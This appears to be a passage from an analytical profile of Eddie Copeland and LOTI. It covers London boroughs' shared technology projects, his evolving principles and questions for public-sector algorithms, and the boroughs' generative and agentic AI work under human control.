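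Copeland turned next to social care because it is the largest item in council budgets. His ideas in 2022 included websites that match people with carers and a pilot of "smart" water bottles to prevent the dehydration that sends many older people to hospital. The GLA lists £56,000 of spending on an assistive technology pilot but gives no results for it.

LOTI's cybersecurity work followed the October 2020 cyberattack on Hackney Council, which disabled services including housing benefit payments and cost the council more than £10 million. Between September 2022 and January 2023, nine boroughs hired the security company Jumpsec to look for weaknesses that an outsider could exploit. Jumpsec found more than 1,400 and gave each borough a list of about five urgent repairs. About 130 of the weaknesses would have rated as medium risk or worse on a standard scoring system. All the boroughs interviewed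 for a separate evaluation thought they were safer afterwards, though they were reluctant to share details of their weaknesses with one another.

This pilot cost £262,400, of which the boroughs paid £170,800. The GLA said the pilot would be worthwhile if it prevented one attack that would have cost at least as much. An attack like Hackney's would cost far more, but nobody can tell whether the repairs prevented one.

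### What the boroughs got for their money

The GLA also credited LOTI's recruitment adviser with saving boroughs £301,000 in fees to commercial recruiters. Adding the savings from the data agreements brings the estimated total to about £1.7 million. LOTI spent £2.5 million in its first four years, £1.8 million of it on staff and hosting. The estimated savings do not cover the whole cost, but the GLA could not put a value on most of LOTI's work.

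In the survey of members, 96% said they were satisfied with LOTI's performance, and every respondent felt supported by its staff. But only 31 people replied, from 18 of the 25 member boroughs, and the GLA interviewed six borough leaders, chosen because they had worked with LOTI from the start. People who had lost interest in LOTI were probably less likely to take part. LOTI commissioned the evaluation from the GLA, which is both a member and a funder.

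Even so, a few respondents did not know how LOTI chose its projects, and others could not keep up with its 70 or so guides and templates. Some called membership "nice to have" and said their councils might drop it if money ran short. Copeland says LOTI will be finished if boroughs decide that working together is more trouble than it is worth.

The GLA also found that LOTI had no formal performance indicators and had not tracked what its projects achieved for Londoners. In the decision that founded LOTI, the Mayor had promised an evaluation plan with key measures and an impact evaluation in mid-2021. The evaluation did not come until January 2024, a delay that Covid-19 may partly explain, and the missing data made it impossible to measure LOTI's impact properly. LOTI expects another full evaluation in 2026-27.

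### Larger programmes since 2023

In July 2023, Copeland announced in *It's time to boost the "I" of LOTI* (Copeland, 2023) that LOTI would also become an "innovation partner" for the people responsible for dealing with London's biggest problems, such as social care and climate change. LOTI had worked mainly with the boroughs' technology teams, and most of their colleagues had little to do with it.

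The new work included a platform for data on rough sleeping, for which the housing ministry and the boroughs provided £340,000. In *Reaping the benefits of collaboration on technology and innovation piece by piece*, an article for the local government magazine The MJ, Copeland writes that the platform combines records from every borough and eight homelessness charities so that housing teams can see patterns across the city. He considers LOTI to be the London office of data analytics he had spent a decade calling for. The platform is good evidence that councils can now combine their data, but he gives no figures for its effect on rough sleeping.

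LOTI used immersive theatre in its work on social care. Actors played Londoners trying to get help, while care directors, companies and charities looked for points where the system failed those Londoners. They then tested bolder ideas, such as recruiting volunteers on a large scale, on mock-ups of services. Testing on mock-ups avoids risk to real residents, but it cannot show how many volunteers would turn up.

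*Internet of Things (IoT) Sensors for Damp and Mould* (Bibby and Blair, 2025) evaluates a project on damp and mould in council housing. LOTI and the GLA sent 170 sensors to 17 boroughs, which had installed 159 by January 2025. Each sensor records temperature and humidity every hour and uploads the readings once a day. Staff receive an alert if a home has spent at least four hours at 14°C or below, or at 26°C or above, and a weekly report ranks homes by their risk of damp.

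Eleven of the 16 councils studied used the sensors to find problems early. Others used them to work out why mould kept returning or to show tenants how ventilation affected it. Staff said the readings helped them avoid unnecessary visits. However, the evaluation relied on 16 interviews and most boroughs had only ten sensors, so its forecasts of large savings are tentative. Many tenants were hard to reach or did not want a sensor, and Camden put some in the homes of its staff's relatives. According to EC1 Echo's *Damp and mould sensor trial deemed a success*, the devices gave only a "partial picture" because they did not record ventilation or boiler use.

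The Mayor provided £10,000 to continue the pilot through the winter. In their second report, *Internet of Things (IoT) Sensors for Damp and Mould (Follow-up)*, Bibby and Blair (2025) found that alerts rose in the cold months, but less than expected, and several councils said the same homes remained at highest risk.

The project had a clear aim, better housing, but it began with a product. Boroughs received the sensors and could decide how to use them, and the first evaluation had to recommend that they define a strategy for using the data. This is close to the mistake that LOTI's method should prevent. LOTI is now combining the readings with data on energy use and insulation for Warmer Homes London, a programme to improve the capital's housing.

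### The case for regional offices

In The MJ, Copeland argued that other regions should have their own version of LOTI. Homelessness and flooding cross council boundaries, so councils need data from their neighbours more than from distant councils. Neighbouring councils could also buy compatible technology, divide experiments between them and stop paying the same consultants to solve the same problem several times. He thinks a region can agree on a technology much more easily than the whole country can, and suggested that each region redesign one major public service and share the results.

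He advises anyone who tries this to make coordination somebody's full-time job, because informal groups talk well but struggle to act. He says councils should pay towards the office so that they care whether it succeeds. He also recommends starting small, since LOTI became something quite different from the organisation its founders planned.

LOTI's record supports his argument about data much better than his argument about technology. The boroughs agreed common rules for sharing information, but they struggled with common software and could not even compile a list of their contracts. Copeland cited the damp sensors as a success, writing that LOTI had installed the same ones across 20 boroughs. But four of the 20 partners in the first evaluation had only shared lessons from sensors they had installed independently, and LOTI's *Smart Retrofit* gives 17 boroughs for the whole pilot. Unless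 more joined later, he overstated how many boroughs had installed the same sensors.

London may also be unusually well suited to such an office. It has 32 boroughs to share the cost, an existing body to host the staff and a city-wide authority that has provided millions of pounds for particular projects. A region with few councils would have to charge each one much more or manage with a smaller team.

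### Standing and public speaking

Copeland was still a member of the Smart London Board in June 2022, according to his London Tech Week speaker profile, *Eddie Copeland*. Apolitical, a learning network for public servants, named him among the world's 100 most influential people in digital government in 2018 and 2019, according to his biography on an OECD website. The 2018 list predates LOTI, so his inclusion must have been based on earlier work.

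Other claims about his influence also come only from his speaker biographies. *Eddie Copeland*, on the Australia and New Zealand School of Government (ANZSOG) website, says he has worked with or advised hundreds of senior officials at the United Nations, the European Commission and national and local governments. It does not identify the projects he advised on or their results.

He still speaks regularly at public-sector events. He was on the programme for the GovTech Show in Salford in October 2025 and for a digital conference run by LGC, a local government magazine, at the Oval in London on 23 June 2026. He remains LOTI's director, according to LOTI's *Our Team* and LGC's *Eddie Copeland, LOTI*, which is on the site for the conference's next edition.

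## His views on algorithms and AI, 2018 to 2026

Copeland turned to rules for algorithmic decision making in February 2018, while still at Nesta and two months after he and his colleagues reported on the HMO pilot. Algorithmic decision making is the use of a computer model to make decisions about people or to help staff make them. Over the next 15 months he drafted a code of principles, turned it into questions, gave up on codes and then decided that the questions were not enough either. At LOTI he has written less about ethics and more about whether councils are organised well enough to benefit from AI.

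### Ten principles for the state

Trendall (2018), in *Nesta proposes public sector code of conduct for AI decision making*, reported the draft code on 23 February. Copeland's reason for asking more of the state than of companies, which he gave in Nesta's *10 principles for public sector use of algorithmic decision making*, was that people can leave a company whose use of data they distrust, but cannot opt out of a service that only the state provides. Some of the decisions could also change a person's life, such as whether to grant council housing or probation. He proposed that public bodies should:

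1. Tell the staff who use an algorithm what it does, what it is for and what effect it should have.
2. Publish details of its training data and assumptions, with an assessment of the risks from bias.
3. Score it from 1 to 5 for its possible impact on a person, so that auditors know where to look first.
4. Publish a list of its inputs, so that others can check for factors such as religion, or for stand-ins such as a person's name.
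5. Tell citizens when an algorithm has influenced how the state treats them, because otherwise they cannot complain.
6. Give auditors an identical test copy, or "sandbox", where they can change the inputs and see what happens.
7. Buy algorithms only from suppliers that can meet the first six principles.
8. Make a named senior member of staff, or the holder of a named post, formally responsible for actions that follow from an algorithm's decision.
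9. Join an insurance scheme, for high-risk uses, that compensates people harmed by mistakes.
10. Evaluate the algorithm's effects and publish the results.

He proposed the test copy as an alternative to publishing the code, which he thought impractical. Too few people could understand the code, no single part of a neural network produces its decision, some systems keep changing as they learn, and suppliers would keep some code secret. Where publishing other details would defeat the system's purpose, as in fraud detection, auditors rather than the public would see them.

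Copeland called this a working draft and asked readers to edit it. He was unsure who should assign the risk scores and whether making a senior manager responsible would stop public bodies from trying algorithms at all.

### From principles to questions

Some readers thought the code was too weak, while others thought it would prevent any use of AI and compared it to the old rule that someone had to walk in front of a car with a red flag. In a follow-up for Nesta, written after Google published its own AI principles in June 2018, Copeland accepted the comparison. He argued that the flag was a sensible precaution while people learned how dangerous cars were, and that hundreds of better rules had since replaced it.

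Tom Forth, one of the readers, argued that several of the principles would be just as reasonable for decisions that people make without an algorithm. Copeland called this fair and gave four reasons for treating algorithms differently. A new technology should meet a higher standard until its risks are known. People feel they can hold a human to account, though he admitted that this preference "may not be entirely rational". A model that draws on unlimited data may become too complicated for anyone to trace its decisions. And a faulty model can repeat its mistake on a huge scale. The last reason is the strongest, since a bad inspector's mistakes affect only the visits that inspector makes. The second is weaker, because there would have been a person to hold to account under his own eighth principle.

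He then rewrote the principles as 20 questions that an organisation should answer before using an algorithm on real cases. They covered the algorithm's purpose, its intended outcomes, how it worked, its limitations and biases, what the organisation would do about those, and who would be accountable. He left organisations to judge how much detail to give and who should see the answers, but he thought they should not use the algorithm if they could not answer every question sufficiently.

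In autumn 2018 he cut the list to ten, keeping the elements he considered most important. He admitted in Nesta's *10 questions to answer before using AI* that 20 had been too many to be useful. A council with a simple, low-risk tool should need only a few minutes to answer the ten questions, while one with a complex system with serious consequences would need much longer.

The questions were easier to fit to different cases, but they moved power from outsiders to the organisation. A council using them could decide that nobody outside needed to see its answers, whereas the principles would have given the public a list of inputs and auditors a test copy.

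### Doubts about codes of ethics

On 16 January 2019 Copeland presented his thinking to the Smart London Board. His slides, in Coldicutt and Copeland's *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias*, divided AI into three levels of complexity and rated how feasible common ethical safeguards were at each. These are three of the ratings:

| Level | Copeland's example | Explain how it works | Avoid data on race or religion | Give auditors a test copy |
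|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: weighs factors that people have chosen | Ranking buildings by fire risk | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| 2: finds the factors itself, then stays fixed | Predicting from case notes which children will go into care | Sometimes possible | Extremely hard or impossible | Possible |
| 3: keeps changing as new data arrives | Spotting suspicious behaviour on station cameras | Sometimes possible | Extremely hard or impossible | Extremely hard or impossible |

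Avoiding sensitive data becomes very hard at Level 2 because a model can infer a person's race or religion from other details, even when neither is in the data.

In January he cautiously concluded that a code was possible "for now", because most public-sector uses were close to Level 1. However, he had cut his own principles to eight. He dropped the risk score, which auditors could have used to decide where to look, and the insurance scheme, which would have compensated people harmed by algorithms.

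In Nesta's *Does the public sector really need a code of AI ethics?*, from early 2019, he went further and wrote "let's ditch the codes". He argued that broad principles such as Google's gave almost no guidance on particular cases, and that detailed codes stopped working as the AI became more complex. He wanted public bodies to train their staff, give them the ten questions and trust their professional judgement.

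The argument proves less than he thought. If a council cannot explain a model that helps decide whether to take a child into care, a code that forbids the model is working as intended. Copeland himself thought complex, changing models were unsuitable for child protection. He disagreed mainly about who should decide whether a model was suitable, and he preferred a professional who knew the case to "a distant policymaker". He also feared that applying a strict rule in every context would exclude useful Level 3 systems from low-risk work such as waste collection.

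This also weakened the questions. In 2018 a council without a sufficient answer was not supposed to go ahead, but now staff could decide for themselves whether a missing answer about training data or assumptions was a reason to stop.

### The questions applied to a housing model

The questions about purpose and intended outcome are easy to answer for Westminster's model. Its purpose is to find unlicensed HMOs, and Copeland used almost the same case, set in Cardiff, to illustrate his first principle. More inspections should make homes safer, though a council would have to consider tenants who might lose their home if inspectors found it unfit.

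The question of how the model works is only slightly harder. The model was near Level 1 because inspectors had suggested its features and staff could describe the few that mattered most, although they could not easily follow one address through all the decision trees.

The questions about limitations and bias are much harder to answer. The model might miss HMOs that landlords hid, and its accuracy was unknown. It also used housing benefit records, so inspectors might visit the homes of poorer tenants more often. A council can list these problems, but can only judge how serious they are by inspecting a fair sample of homes, including some that the model ranks low.

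That makes it hard to say what the council has done to reduce the problems. The randomised trial would have been a good answer, but it was abandoned. Accountability is easier, because the council can name a manager and require an inspector to check each address before acting. Deciding how much to tell the public is awkward, because a landlord who knows the inputs might work out how to avoid attention.

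A council can easily answer the questions about what it intends, but the difficult ones need evidence that it may not have before it starts. Westminster could have given reasonable written answers to nearly all the questions and still sent its inspectors out with a poor list.

A model that ranked families from social workers' notes would be harder in almost every respect. Staff could not be sure that it ignored race or religion, and a mistake could lead to an unjustified investigation or leave a child in danger. By Copeland's rule of thumb, a council that could not explain such a model should not use it.

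### Voluntary questions and the Helsinki workshop

The questions are voluntary, so a careless council can skip them, and a council that wants a particular product can write whatever answers allow it to buy it. Copeland replied that public bodies already had to obey data protection and other laws, and that getting AI wrong in any important area would severely damage their reputation. "One would hope that that would be incentive enough", he wrote. He also thought that handing the difficult decisions to someone else would "infantilise" staff and make them feel less responsible.

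Copeland expected organisations to produce their answers when challenged, but a family cannot challenge a model it doesn't know about. Reputational pressure therefore works only if people find out about the model. The family also cannot go to another provider, which was Copeland's original reason for holding the state to a higher standard.

His reply relied partly on a right to an explanation when no human took part in a decision, and the law on such decisions has also changed. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that, since 5 February 2026, British law has replaced a general ban on significant decisions made wholly by computer, with narrow exceptions, by a more permissive system of safeguards. Councils must still explain the logic of such decisions, but they have more freedom to make them.

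On 25 April 2019 Copeland attended a workshop in Helsinki where several European cities expected to write shared principles for AI. Afterwards, in Nesta's *What would it take to help cities innovate responsibly with AI?*, he concluded that even questions would not change how people worked, though he kept them as one of four components of his approach. He wrote that cities should also use a method that starts from the result they want and considers solutions other than AI, involve people from varied backgrounds, and train staff in the skills and attitudes they need. LOTI later adopted much the same method for its projects.

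He still saw no need for new ethical principles. He argued that cities already had laws and values, and that if people could not assume cities meant to act legally and ethically, those cities had a much bigger problem than AI. This is a reasonable point about intentions, but the bias he had described in January does not depend on them. He ended by urging cities to stop discussing the subject in the abstract and test their methods on real projects.

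### The government's transparency standard

Central government took up one of the ideas Copeland had moved away from. In November 2021 it published an Algorithmic Transparency Standard, a form on which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. The form has a short summary for the public and a longer part covering the tool's owner, purpose, data, human oversight and risks. In February 2024 the government announced that its own departments, but not councils, would have to use the standard.

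The form resembles Copeland's first, second and eighth principles, but has no score from 1 to 5, no test copy and no compensation. It is stricter than his questions in one respect, because organisations are asked to publish their answers routinely. The similarity is not evidence that he influenced the form, since he had pointed out in 2019 that nearly all codes made the same recommendations.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), which worked on the standard, named Copeland to its refreshed advisory board on 10 September 2021, alongside specialists such as Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic (*Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK*, 2021). He joined only weeks before the standard came out, and his role was to advise. The board closed on 9 September 2023, according to CDEI's *Advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021).

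In its one-page guide for council leaders, LOTI (2023) told councils to share details of their AI models through the standard. Worthy, Horvath and colleagues (2026) still found it unclear what councils used AI for or how the public could scrutinise it. They cited a Local Government Association estimate that around 70% of councils used AI in frontline services, placed the London boroughs among the leaders, and credited LOTI with coordinating the work.

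### Generative AI in the boroughs

The guide was part of LOTI's response to generative AI, which produces text, images or code from requests in ordinary language. Any member of staff could now use AI without a data science team, so a council might have hundreds of small uses to oversee instead of a few large models.

LOTI began with a survey in May 2023. More than a third of the 37 respondents knew of no use of generative AI in their organisation, according to UKAuthority's *LOTI identifies how councils can use generative AI*. LOTI's *Guidance on Generative AI* describes the four documents LOTI published that September: the leaders' page, practical advice for all staff, a technical guide for heads of IT written with the company Faculty, and a summary of the research.

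The leaders' page lists principles of the kind that Copeland had called insufficient. It tells councils to be fair, transparent, accountable and secure, to keep humans "in-the-loop" where needed and to give residents a simple way to appeal. The other guides are closer to what he had wanted after Helsinki, with steps for staff to follow and examples of possible uses.

His preference for questions is clearer in the Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI*, which LOTI wrote with the association and the regulators for equality and data protection. It gives officers in different roles questions and prompts. Procurement is a good time to ask them because the council can still decide not to buy.

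LOTI started an AI network in 2024 that had more than 200 borough officers by 2025, according to its *Responsible AI*. LOTI has also set up a data ethics service to help boroughs with difficult projects. LOTI's *How should councils approach using AI in adults social care* explains that, in research LOTI published in July 2024, officers from six councils described problems in social care and housing before Faculty suggested uses for AI. This order followed Copeland's advice to start with the problem.

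In one of the more fully reported trials, Ealing Council gave Microsoft Copilot to 250 staff for four months in 2024. In the council's survey, 86% said it saved them at least 30 minutes a day, and up to 25% said it saved more than 90. One manager reported making a staff survey in under half an hour instead of several days. Staff also found Copilot inconsistent and wanted it to work with other systems such as Mosaic, according to LOTI's *Learnings and Reflections from GenAI Trial at Ealing Council*. The time savings are staff's own estimates, and they do not show whether the documents were as good or whether the council got more done in the time saved.

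LOTI (2026) reported that by mid-2026 its members had tried dozens of new uses of AI in a year, and 600 people had taken its course on writing prompts. That July it began piloting a shared prompt library, which grew out of one in Croydon, according to LOTI's *Blog Archives*. These figures show a lot of activity but don't measure its effect on services.

Copeland has left most of the writing on AI to colleagues such as Sam Nutt and Sarbjit Bakhshi. His page in *Latest insights from LOTI* lists 12 posts from May 2024 to July 2026, and only one is mainly about AI. That post, *Putting in place the enabling conditions for AI*, appeared on 5 May 2026 and drew on his recent visits to borough leadership teams.

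He told them that "you cannot procure your way out of hard organisational change". AI needs support from technology, data, people and processes. Old systems may not be able to exchange information with new tools. A multi-year contract makes little sense when a better product arrives every five months. A council also needs to know what it would do if a major AI supplier collapsed.

Copeland warned about "skills debt". Experienced staff can save time by letting AI draft a report because they know enough to correct it. But if they stop writing reports themselves, in three years they may no longer have the skill to check the AI's drafts. Ealing's survey could not have detected this because it covered only four months.

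Copeland also criticised the "fantasy business case", in which a team has to promise savings before it has tried anything. He advised councils to run several small experiments and judge the return on all of them together. This works only if they measure how a service performs before they introduce AI. LOTI repeated the point in June in *Baselining, the key to unlocking value in local government using AI*, noting how often suppliers promise big savings. The advice is good, but the GLA's 2024 evaluation had found that LOTI had not always followed it.

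The article is mainly about how councils can get results from AI and does not include the ten questions, though Copeland repeated his old fear that misusing residents' data could set back useful applications by years. He also asked where residents need to be "seen, heard and validated" by a person rather than a chatbot.

### AI agents and human control

In April 2026 LOTI began to study AI agents, systems that can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Residents were already using generative AI to write information requests, challenge parking fines and query their council tax. LOTI feared that this would overwhelm the boroughs, a problem it calls "agentic flooding". Its public account of the project gives no figures for the increase.

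Several boroughs mapped how they handled information requests, council tax and first contact with adult social care. LOTI then worked with Barking and Dagenham and techUK to look at what councils could buy or build. LOTI's *Agentic AI in Council Services* recommends one reusable system for the start of a case instead of a separate product for every service. The system would guide the resident through the request, ask for missing evidence, summarise the request, flag risks and pass the case to the council's existing software. This resembles the shared parts Copeland proposed for government in 2014. The project has produced designs and indicative timetables, but no evidence yet of how well such an agent would work. LOTI's next step is to share knowledge and win support from senior leaders.

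LOTI has meanwhile become stricter about human control. It had earlier begun a study, *Humans in the Loop*, of what staff who oversee automated systems should do, but it now prefers the phrase "humans in the lead". In May 2026, *Humans in the Lead*, a legal guide LOTI produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, stated as a core principle that a person must always be able to control an automated process, explain what happened and answer to the resident. The guide warns that human review must be more than a token gesture.

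This rule is stricter than Copeland would accept in 2019, when he opposed requiring a full explanation for every use of AI. The large language models behind today's agents are also much harder to explain than the housing model. LOTI's proposed system partly avoids the conflict, because the agent would prepare the case and existing council systems would then take over. But an officer who reads only the agent's summary may not notice what it has left out, and would then struggle to explain the decision.
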